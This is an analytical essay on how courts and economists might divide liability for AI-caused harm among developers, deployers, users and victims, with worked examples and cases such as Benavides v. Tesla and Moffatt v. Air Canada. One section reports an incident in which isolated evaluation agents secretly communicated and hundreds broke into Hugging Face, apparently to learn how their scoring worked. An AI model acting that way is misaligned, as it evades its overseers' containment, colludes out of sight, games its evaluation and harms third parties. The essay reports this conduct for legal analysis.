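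Few people crossed a threshold, in 10 of 258 answers from those who had learned such a rule and 3 of 131 from those who had not. Of those who crossed and gave an explanation, most appealed to the facts and none mentioned the money. One participant raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the level that made it liable for the whole award. The participant's explanation assumed that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which the case description didn't say. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to keep the victim from losing the whole claim, and gave the same reasons as before.

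Nguyen and colleagues use both halves of the study to support their proposed exception, joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. If blame shifts to a user with little money, the victim may never be compensated for that share unless they can collect it from the deployer. And if jurors rarely change their findings to reach a particular outcome, they are unlikely to find an innocent company at fault. Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability, already make similar exceptions for certain kinds of pollution.

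The first half of the argument works for blame that moves to the user. In the last row of the table for the leaked manuscript, joint and several liability raises the victim's recovery from $30,000 to $75,000. But the researchers acknowledge that it does nothing about the 15 points of blame that moved to the victim. In 23 of the 97 answers, only the victim received extra blame.

The evidence for the second half is weaker. For ordinary joint and several liability, which the researchers propose, the estimated effect was 0.6 points, with a confidence interval from -6.4 to 7.5. The researchers also didn't tell participants who could pay, because courts generally leave that out too, but a real juror might guess that a restaurant owner has less money than an AI company.

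Read literally, the proposal might not cover a developer that only licenses its model to others, since it neither deploys nor uses the model itself. A legislature would have to include developers explicitly if it wanted the customer in the deleted-data example to be able to collect from all three parties.

### The fourth share

The Shapley value raises the same question about the model's share. Suppose a $100,000 loss needed failings by the developer, the deployer and the user, so each owes a third. If the court counts the model's behaviour as a fourth necessary failing, each of the four has a quarter, and someone has to absorb the model's $25,000. The possible results, in thousands of dollars, are:

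| Where the model's share goes | Developer | Deployer | User | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the developer | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| To the deployer | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| To all three in proportion | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| To nobody | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If the model misbehaved because of careless training, passing its quarter to the developer counts the same failing twice, since a careful developer would have prevented it. The court should treat the developer and the model as one party from the start, so that the developer, deployer and user each bear a third. Georgia's courts do something similar when they regard an employer and its employee as a single wrongdoer. Merging two parties before the calculation can give a different result from adding their shares afterwards, just as splitting a company in two can change the shares.

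Passing the model's quarter to the deployer has a similar problem, because the deployer's own quarter already reflects its failure to limit what the agent could do. A legislature might still want the deployer to pay more because it chose to use an agent and profits from it, but that would be vicarious liability, not a measure of how much harm the deployer's carelessness added.

Dividing the quarter in proportion gives the same result as never counting the model, but only because everyone's failing was equally necessary. The original deleted-data example shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose the developer took every reasonable precaution and the agent had the deletion fault anyway. The model's behaviour now takes the developer's place in the table of hypothetical losses, so its share is $40,000. The deployer's share is still $40,000 and the user's $20,000. In thousands of dollars, the court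 could do any of the following:

| What happens to the model's 40 | Developer | Deployer | User | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays it | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| The deployer pays it | 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| The deployer and user pay it in proportion | 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 |
| The court treats the fault as part of the background | 0 | 65 | 25 | 10 |
| Nobody pays it | 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

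The fourth row repeats the earlier division for a fault nobody could have foreseen. The deployer takes on $25,000 of the model's $40,000, which came from combining the fault with the missing backup. The user takes on the $5,000 that came from combining the fault with the vague instruction, and the customer bears the remaining $10,000.

This division reflects contribution better than splitting the $40,000 in proportion, which makes the deployer and user pay $100,000 between them although their carelessness added only $90,000. It also shows that the responsibility gap here is $10,000, the only part of the loss with no careless person behind it. The model's 40% of the blame comes to $40,000, but careless people contributed to $30,000 of that. If the developer had to pay the remaining $10,000 even without being at fault, the customer would be fully compensated, with the deployer paying $65,000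 and the user $25,000.

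## How the division affects the care taken beforehand

All the divisions so far start from a loss that has already happened. But companies that know how courts divide losses can consider this when deciding how careful to be, so a split that looks fair afterwards may give them too little reason to prevent the harm.

Suppose a developer and a deployer together create an expected harm of 100, in thousands of dollars. Each can take a precaution that costs 30 and removes 40 of the harm:

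| Who takes care | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One of them | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Both | 20 | 60 | 80 |

Both companies should take care. But if each pays half of any harm, a precaution saves the company that takes it only 20, because the other company gets half the benefit. Neither will spend 30 to save 20, so each pays 50. If both had taken care, each would have paid only 40 (30 for the precaution and 10 for half of the remaining harm).

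Now suppose a company pays only if it was careless, and only for the harm that due care would have prevented. Each company then takes care, because care costs it 30 and carelessness would cost it 40. This is the Shapley division with a due-care baseline, since each company's carelessness adds 40 to the harm whatever the other does. The victim bears the remaining 20 unless the law makes someone strictly liable for it.

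### Why shares of the harm weaken incentives

The trouble with equal shares is an instance of a general result that the economist Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). The theorem is about a team that divides its output, but the reasoning also applies to harm. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a short version. Let $s_i(x)$ be what party $i$ pays when the total harm is $x$. To choose the right level of care, each party must bear the full cost of any extra harm it causes, so

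$$s_i'(x) = 1 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

But if the payments always add up to the harm, then

$$\sum_i s_i'(x) = 1,$$

and both equations can hold only if there is a single party. Border points out that this argument covers only smooth sharing rules, and that ruling out the others takes a longer proof.

The theorem applies when payments depend only on the size of the harm. A court can avoid the problem by also looking at what each party did, as in the due-care version of the example.

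In *Joint Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) summarise their 1989 work on two firms that dump waste in one landfill, where each extra tonne does more damage than the last. If the firms are strictly liable and pay in proportion to what they dumped, both dump too much, even if they can afford to pay, because part of the cost of one firm's extra waste falls on the other. Charging each firm for its marginal contribution to the damage would correct this, but the firms would then pay more in total than the damage.

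Negligence law does better at encouraging care. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, showed that if courts set due care at the level that minimises total costs, any way of dividing liability between careless parties leads both to take care. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty*, sets out the proof. If the other party is careful, a careless party pays for the whole harm, so care is cheaper. Both parties would prefer to be careless only if each then paid less than it would have spent on due care. Their combined costs, including the whole harm, would then be lower than the cost of due care, which contradicts the assumption that due care minimises the total.

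Suppose a court would charge the developer 99 and the deployer 1 if both were careless. The developer takes care to avoid paying 99. If the deployer were still careless, it alone would owe the entire expected harm of 60, so it takes care too. The court therefore never applies the lopsided split, and replacing it with the Shapley value would change nothing.

This incentive to take care depends on a party paying for all the harm it added when it was the only careless one. Kornhauser and Revesz show that several liability can prevent this. If a court attributes half of the harm to a careful deployer because its product was also involved, nobody pays for that half, and the developer again has too little reason to take care. Dividing liability by percentage of fault avoids the problem, because a careful company is assigned no share.

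Golding finds that the sharing rule can matter when the parties have better information than the court, and that allowing contribution can then work better than forbidding it. Developers usually know more about their models than a court does, so how blame is divided probably still has some effect on care.

### When one precaution is enough

Suppose a harm of 80 occurs only if both companies are careless, and either could prevent it by spending 50. If both are careless, the Shapley value assigns each a share of 40. Taking care would reduce a company's share to zero, but the company would spend 50 to save 40, so neither acts and the harm of 80 occurs. This differs from Triantafyllou and colleagues' theorem, in which better conduct can increase a party's blame.

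The deployer in the deleted-data example could face the same choice. If the figures are expected losses and the other two parties are careless, a backup costing 50 would save 80 of the 100. But the deployer's share is only 40, so it would rather pay that than pay for the backup. In general, when harm requires a combination of failings, the Shapley value splits the loss from that combination among parties who could each have prevented all of it.

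If any one of four bystanders could prevent a $100 harm for $60, but the law would charge each of them only $25, none will act. Dillbary (2013), in *Tortfest*, calls this "dilution of liability", and it gets worse as the number of parties grows.

Dilution can also be useful. In another of Dillbary's examples, campers each have to spend $40 to stop their fires from destroying a $90 cabin. Any one fire is enough to destroy it, so every camper must be careful, whereas one bystander can prevent the whole harm. If two campers split the loss equally, each would spend $40 to avoid paying $45. With three, each share falls to $30, and campers who expect one another to be careless would rather pay that. This is the right outcome because three precautions would cost $120, more than the cabin is worth.

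### The least-cost avoider

Economists usually answer the bystander problem by putting all the liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If the developer could prevent the harm of 80 at a cost of 50 and the deployer at a cost of 60, the court would charge the developer all 80, and the developer would take the precaution.

According to Dillbary, Landes and Posner explain indemnity as follows. Suppose a general contractor could prevent a $100 harm for $60 and its subcontractor could prevent it for $55. If they split liability equally, each would owe only $50 for the harm, so neither acts. If the contractor can pass all the liability to the subcontractor, the subcontractor acts. An unequal split can also cause too much care. If prevention costs the subcontractor only $10 and the contractor bears 75% of the liability, both act, and the contractor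 wastes $60.

A court can reach the same result and keep the Shapley value by deciding that due care required the precaution only from the party that could take it at lower cost. If only the developer had to act, the deployer did nothing wrong and is a null party. The developer's carelessness adds 80 with or without the deployer, so the shares are 80 and 0. The original 40/40 split failed because it used baselines in which both companies had to take a precaution when one was enough.

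Making one party pay for all the harm is a mistake when both should take care. In the example at the start of this section, if the developer had to pay for everything, it would take its precaution but the deployer would not, and the total cost would be 90 instead of 80. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, conclude from Shavell's 1987 work on accident law that liability should fall on whoever can reduce harm most cheaply, but that any party that faces no liability will invest too little in safety.

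### Who should add the confirmation check?

Suppose a customer loses data because an agent deleted it without asking for confirmation. The developer could have trained the model to ask, and the deployer could have made its tool block every deletion until the user approved it. In the PocketOS incident, the cloud host could also have required confirmation before its systems wiped a storage volume.

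I think the least-cost avoider is usually the company that controls the software that carries out the command. A check in that software works whatever the model does, while a model trained to ask before acting may fail to ask when it matters. In the deleted-data example, this company is probably the deployer. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) that firms selling AI products to users often add their own safety settings to a model.

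However, the developer has an advantage of scale. If it supplies 500 deployers, building the check once for $100,000 is cheaper than having each deployer spend $2,000, a total of $1 million. It may therefore be best for the developer to supply the check, switched on by default. A deployer that switched it off would then be the one at fault.

The user is a less likely candidate. Reading one list of files takes seconds, but the user must do it for every task, perhaps without knowing about the deletion fault or the missing backup. Still, a confirmation check works only if the user reads it, so the burden of the check includes the user's time.

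In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sees a growing consensus, with many caveats, that developers are the least-cost avoiders of AI harm. Trout cites Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, among others, but does not argue for the view. The view is more convincing when harm comes from a dangerous ability that only the developer can remove than when it comes from a missing confirmation check.

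Courts should ask who *could* have controlled the agent, not only who did. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if liability depended on actual control, operators could avoid liability by failing to control their agents.

Even a court that always finds the right party afterwards may not produce enough care. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, consider strangers who know their own costs but not each other's. Each may skip a precaution in the hope that the other takes it or turns out to be the cheaper avoider. Suppose the harm is 80 and each party's cost of preventing it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. Their formulas then give:

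| Rule | Each takes care if it costs less than | Chance of harm | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law names one party in advance, which pays everything | 80 for that party, 0 for the other | 0% | 40 |
| Each pays a fine of 40 for not taking care, whether or not harm occurs | 40 | 25% | 40 |
| The court identifies the cheaper avoider afterwards | 30.6 | 38% | 42.2 |
| The parties split the harm equally | 26.7 | 44% | 44.4 |

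Dividing blame equally gives the worst result. Naming one party in advance works as well as fines in this case, but it can do worse if that party's precaution turns out to be expensive. Fines work as intended only if the parties are not also liable in tort, so victims would have to get compensation from somewhere else, such as their own insurance.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa expect parties with a contract to learn each other's costs, so a developer and its deployers should do better than strangers. They could also share the cost of a precaution. If each paid 25 towards the precaution that costs 50, each would avoid a charge of 40.

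### Bargaining between developers and deployers

Contracts may not completely solve the problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several deployers. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates an access fee with each deployer. The deployers also invest in safety and compete for customers. Because the deployers bear the cost of accidents, the developer benefits from a safer model only by charging more for it.

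Suppose a safety fix would cost the developer $150,000 and save each of 20 deployers $10,000. If the developer can raise its fees by only half of what each deployer saves, it would collect an extra $100,000, so it doesn't make the fix, even though the fix would save the deployers $200,000 in total. The deployers would pay more if they negotiated together, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem.

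Tsoy reports similar results when the developer is also liable for accidents. This is plausible because companies that bargain over fees can shift some of the cost of liability to each other. How the law divides liability between developer and deployer may therefore affect safety less than whether the two together pay for the harm.

In Tsoy's economic model, minimum safety standards for either the developer's AI model or the deployers' products never reduce safety investment, but very strict standards can lead deployers to stop using the AI model or drive the developer out of the market. In an earlier economic model by Laufer and colleagues, with one developer and one deployer, weak regulation could make safety worse. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and covers everyday errors, not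 catastrophes.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds a similar shortfall in how much deployers check their agents' work. A deployer pays the full cost of checking, but other companies benefit from the tools and safety knowledge that result. If the deployer also bears only a fraction of the harm when an agent fails, it checks too little.

### Companies that cannot pay

Liability gives a company less reason to take care if the company cannot pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million loss, and could remove the risk for $30,000. The expected harm is $100,000, so the precaution is worthwhile. But the start-up can lose only its $1 million, so its own expected loss is $10,000 and it skips the precaution. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) credits this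 point to Shavell and applies it to AI legal services. Many of the providers are young companies with little money, and they often limit their liability by contract as well.

Joint and several liability can help by making a richer company responsible for a poorer one's share. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* describes this as making one wrongdoer the insurer of another. A large developer would then have a reason to check whether its deployers are careful and solvent.

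But joint and several liability can also lead a second company to stop taking care. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect. Suppose a deployer has no money and is always careless. The harm is certain to occur, but is 60 if the developer takes care and 100 if it doesn't. The developer is strictly liable for half of the harm under several liability and for all of it under joint and several liability:

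| Most the developer can pay in damages | Cost of its care | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | Careless, since care saves 20 | Careful, since care saves 40 |
| 60 | 15 | Careful, since care saves 20 | Careless, since it pays 60 either way |

The rich developer takes care only under joint and several liability, and the poorer one only under several liability. The larger bill under joint and several liability would use up all the money the poorer developer has for damages, so taking care would save it nothing. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither rule is always better for deterrence, and that the same is true under negligence.

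Uncertain proof also affects how much defendants expect to pay. In another of their examples, two solvent defendants caused a $100 loss, and the victim has an independent 50% chance of winning against each. The defendants expect to pay $50 in total under several liability and $75 under joint and several liability, because a single win is enough to recover everything. If they were careless, the higher figure gives them better incentives. But most of the increase falls on the defendant with the smaller share of fault. A defendant with 25% of the fault expects to pay $31.25 instead of $12.50, while the other's expected payment rises only from $37.50 to $43.75.

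### Insurance

Insurance can restore the start-up's incentive to take care. If an insurer charges $100,000 for cover without the precaution and almost nothing with it, an insured start-up will spend the $30,000 on the precaution. But a start-up that expects to lose only $10,000 if uninsured has no financial reason to buy cover, so the law may have to require it.

The insurer also has to know whether the start-up took the precaution. If it charges the same premium either way, the precaution saves the start-up nothing. Economists call this weakening of incentives moral hazard. Trout lists several ways for insurers to limit it, including deductibles, monitoring and refusing cover to companies that ignore safety standards. An insurer that covers many deployers could, for example, notice a pattern of deleted databases and require a confirmation check.

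Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophic risks to people who are not the product's customers. There is less evidence that companies take too little care to prevent small, frequent accidents. In 2025, insurance brokers generally thought that existing policies would cover most AI losses seen by then, but insurers had begun to add exclusions for AI. Existing policies almost certainly exclude some of the largest risks, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

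Trout tests whether AI developers could pay for a catastrophe by considering a loss of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each bear such a loss, while smaller start-ups might not. Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. A developer could not rely only on an insurer it owned alone, because nobody independent would then check its precautions. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but it did not fund the research.

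### Small developers and open-weight models

Heavy liability could also discourage useful products. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* warns that it can make companies too cautious when a technology's risks are uncertain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that success will come to depend partly on having enough capital to absorb liability, which favours large companies. Nguyen and colleagues, in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), accept that joint and several liability could slow innovation by smaller developers and deployers. They think stronger incentives to make models safe and buy insurance would outweigh any such slowdown, but they do not estimate the size of either effect.

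Exempting small companies altogether would leave their victims uncompensated and might encourage large companies to pass risky work to them. A better way to protect a small company is the limit suggested earlier, which confines its joint liability to the harm it helped cause.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would instead protect frontier developers that join a private governance scheme from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. These developers would remain liable under other statutes and for harm from their own use of the models. A weaker version would only presume that they are not liable for users' misuse and let the victim try to prove otherwise. The full protection could again leave a precaution untaken. If the developer could prevent the harm most cheaply but is immune, and the user has no money, liability gives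 neither of them a reason to act. The private scheme would then have to require the precaution.

The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't repair copies that others already have, and it may not know who the deployers are. If it gives the model away, it also can't recover the cost of making the model safer by raising an access fee. Under joint and several liability, it could have to pay the damages owed by strangers who have no money.

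Whether liability requires fault can determine whether a developer releases a model. Suppose a careful open-weight release would bring other people $10 million in benefits and cause $1 million in harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent, while the developer would earn $500,000. Under strict liability for all the harm, the developer would cancel this worthwhile release. Under negligence, it would go ahead, and the victims would bear the $1 million unless insurance or a public fund paid. If the unavoidable harm were $20 million, negligence would prevent the release only if a court was willing to treat publishing the model as careless in itself.

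## How real incidents have been divided

The best-documented division of blame between a company and the user of its automated system comes from *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida. The jury assigned Tesla and the driver each a percentage of the blame, and the court papers show what each side thought would have prevented the crash.

### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Tahoe then struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, according to a pre-trial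 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

Tesla was both developer and deployer, because it had developed Autopilot and built it into the car. McGee was the user. The victims were bystanders, whereas most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*.

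Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate said that the car lacked three features that could have prevented the crash. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla on appeal, lists them: geofencing to stop McGee from using Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that he was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane, which would have stopped the car before it hit the Tahoe. The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers about what the system could do.

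Tesla blamed McGee alone, arguing that no driver-assistance system of this type could have prevented the crash. The Chamber adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that the plaintiffs couldn't name any car on sale in 2019 that would have avoided the collision. The trial judge had largely rejected the argument that only the driver was to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, so the dispute went to a jury.

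### From percentages to dollars

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Tesla therefore owed only its own share of the compensation, under Florida's rule of several liability. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's payments as $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which implies these totals, in millions of dollars:

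| Victim | Whole loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | 59 | 19.5 | 39.5 |
| Angulo | 70 | 23.1 | 46.9 |
| Total | 129 | 42.6 | 86.4 |

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so Tesla's bill came to about $242.6 million.

Joint and several liability could have roughly tripled the compensation that Tesla owed, depending on how the court treated McGee's settlement. The table uses two invented settlement figures, again in millions of dollars:

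| Rule | McGee paid 1: Tesla owes | Victims receive | McGee paid 20: Tesla owes | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 42.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 | 62.6 |
| Joint and several, court deducts what McGee paid | 128 | 129 | 109 | 129 |
| Joint and several, court deducts McGee's 67% | 42.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 | 62.6 |

If few drivers could pay close to $86.4 million, the choice between the first two rows determines whether the manufacturer or the victims bear most of the loss. Tesla's share was 33%, so a threshold of 25% would have made it jointly liable, but a threshold of about 50% would not have helped these victims.

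If McGee had been the one injured and fault had been divided the same way, he would have recovered nothing in most states, as Marquette notes, because he was more than half at fault. In a state with pure comparative negligence, he could have collected 33% of his loss from Tesla.

### The missing counterfactuals

To calculate Shapley shares, a court would need two more figures: the loss if only Tesla had been careless, and the loss if only McGee had been. The first is probably zero, since an attentive driver would have stopped at the stop sign. The second is the loss that McGee would have caused, while looking for his phone, in a car that Tesla had designed with due care. If this loss is $x$ million dollars, the shares are

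$$\text{Tesla} = \frac{129 - x}{2}, \qquad \text{McGee} = \frac{129 + x}{2}.$$

| Loss with the safer car ($x$) | Tesla | McGee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 (50%) | 64.5 (50%) |
| 43.9 | 42.6 (33%) | 86.4 (67%) |
| 100 | 14.5 (11%) | 114.5 (89%) |
| 129 | 0 | 129 (100%) |

The plaintiffs' account of the crash fits the first row, and Tesla's fits the last. The jury's percentages match the second row, where the safer car would have prevented about two-thirds of the expected loss. They also match the first row, where the safer car would have prevented all of it, if McGee is weighted as twice as culpable as Tesla. The 33% verdict doesn't show which of these the jurors believed, or whether they reasoned this way at all.

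Each missing feature raises a different factual question. Geofencing would have turned Autopilot off, but McGee might still have reached for the phone. Electrek writes that he reached for it because he believed Autopilot would prevent a crash, which suggests that he would have been more careful without it. A camera might have triggered an alarm, but the car was travelling at about 28 metres per second, so the alarm would have had to come early. Automatic braking would have helped only if it worked while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

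The court would also have to decide which of these features due care required. The Chamber says that none was customary in 2019. If the baseline were industry practice, $x$ would be 129 and Tesla would owe nothing. But Florida's standard for a design is the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, which can be ahead of what manufacturers usually install. The Chamber argues more persuasively that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and may be hit from behind. That is a reason to leave this braking feature out of the baseline, but not the camera.

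The claim about the name "Autopilot" is harder to fit into the calculation, because calculating the Shapley value means changing one party's conduct while keeping the other's the same. If an accurate name would have kept McGee's eyes on the road, correcting Tesla's conduct would also have corrected his. A court that held his behaviour fixed would miss this effect of Tesla's marketing. It could instead ask what McGee would have done if Tesla had described the system accurately, but only he could say much about that, and he had reasons to blame Tesla.

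Tesla held some of the other evidence. The company had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. In October 2025 the judge penalised Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, Electrek reports.

### The punitive damages and the appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, ruling that the evidence more than supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

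Much of the argument is about the $200 million in punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages divide the victims' loss, while punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct, and a company with a minor share of a loss may still have behaved very badly. The Foundation's other objection, that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough to punish, does not depend on the percentages.

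The percentages could, however, affect the size of the punitive damages. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages. If "net" means Tesla's $42.6 million share, the limit would be about $127.7 million, and Tesla would pay about $170.3 million in total. If it means the victims' whole $129 million loss, the limit would be $387 million, and the punitive award could stand.

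Under the states' approach, each percentage point of fault would therefore cost Tesla about $5.2 million, of which only $1.3 million is compensation. Tesla's share would have to reach 52% before the full $200 million in punitive damages fitted under the limit. A jury dividing the victims' loss would also be setting the maximum punitive damages, possibly without realizing it.

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). If the appeal removes only the punitive damages, Tesla will have saved about $17 million by refusing the offer, before legal costs and interest.

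### When one company holds every role

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

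OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that its public statements about safety were misleading.

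OpenAI trained the agents, ran them and set their task, so it was the developer, deployer and user. METR's findings suggest possible failings in more than one of these roles. An agent that attacks a stranger's systems to learn about its own scoring may reflect a problem with training, which is the developer's job. Agents that communicate when they should be isolated point to a problem with containment, which is the deployer's job. An outsider doesn't need to know how much each failing contributed, because the same company would pay any damages. The split would have mattered a great deal if another firm had run the evaluation on a model licensed from OpenAI.

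Counting the agents separately would make even less sense. With about 700 attackers, probably no single agent was necessary, so a but-for test applied to each agent could clear all of them. The test works if it is applied instead to OpenAI's failure to contain its evaluation properly.

The other possible contributor is the victim. Suppose a break-in costs a platform $1 million and could not have happened without a careless gap in the platform's own security. These figures are invented, and so is the carelessness. The shares, in thousands of dollars, depend on how the court counts the AI company:

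| How the court sees the incident | AI company | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| One AI company and one careless platform | 500 | 500 |
| Three necessary failings by the AI company, each counted as a party | 750 | 250 |
| The platform took due care | 1,000 | 0 |

The first row follows the earlier rule that a court should treat commonly owned parties as one. If this seems too generous to the attacker's side, a judge could correct it with weights.

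Whether the platform's security should affect the damages depends on whether the break-in is treated as intentional or negligent. In most American states, a victim's carelessness is no defence to an intentional wrong, so a burglar generally can't reduce the damages by pointing out that the door was unlocked. A company that carelessly lets its agents escape did not intend a break-in, so its lawyers would describe the case as negligence, for which the victim's carelessness does count. The AI company's damages would then be reduced when a human intruder's would not. One way to avoid this is to treat an agent's intrusion as intentional for this purpose, even if the company was only careless.

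If the court counts the platform's defences, it should compare them with what a reasonable platform had in July 2026. Few platforms are likely to have prepared for hundreds of cooperating agents. As such attacks become familiar, the standard will rise for both platforms and companies that run agents. Blycha and colleagues argue that deployers ought to know about this kind of harm from published incidents, even if nobody could predict exactly what an agent would do. Monroy suggests in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

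California's suit is unlikely to settle how Hugging Face's loss should be divided. The plaintiff is the state, not Hugging Face, so the court can decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate without dividing that loss.

### A chatbot with no visible supplier

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered the liability of only one company. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after flying. The airline's policy did not allow this. In 2024 the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

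Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected this. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to another page of the airline's website, which gave the correct policy. The tribunal didn't reduce the award for this, because a customer has no reason to think one part of a website is more accurate than another.

The deployer therefore bore 100% of the loss, but that does not show how much a supplier deserved to bear. The tribunal could not compare Air Canada's conduct with a developer's because the airline gave it no information about the nature of the chatbot. If an outside firm had supplied the system, a contract might have let the airline recover the money, though recovering C$650 would hardly justify the legal fees.

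In other cases the plaintiff sues the supplier directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which Blycha and colleagues also cite, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that the plaintiff could pursue the claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Under this theory, a rejected applicant can sue one vendor instead of many employers.

### An alleged component supplier

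Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued its owner, Character Technologies, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the service heavily. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, where they had worked on similar technology. Character Technologies was both developer and deployer, and the son was both user and victim. Garcia claimed, among other things, that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

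In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue, including the component claim. The judge ruled that Garcia's allegations, if true, could make Google liable. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle this case and several similar ones, without publishing the terms. No court decided whether the allegations were true or how large Google's share would be.

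At trial, the court would have needed a baseline to compare Google's conduct with. If it chose a company that had supplied nothing, it would have had to ask whether Character Technologies could have obtained the same technology elsewhere. Using a careful supplier as the baseline would have required the court to decide what such a supplier does when a customer builds a risky product, for example, whether it demands age limits or refuses the business. Counting the two founders and their company as three separate parties could also have changed Google's share of the blame, even if Google's conduct were the same.

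### The safety driver and the switched-off brakes

The technical record of Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018 is unusually good because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, published a detailed report in 2019. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of safety drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

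The investigation produced the kind of counterfactual missing from *Benavides*. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three.

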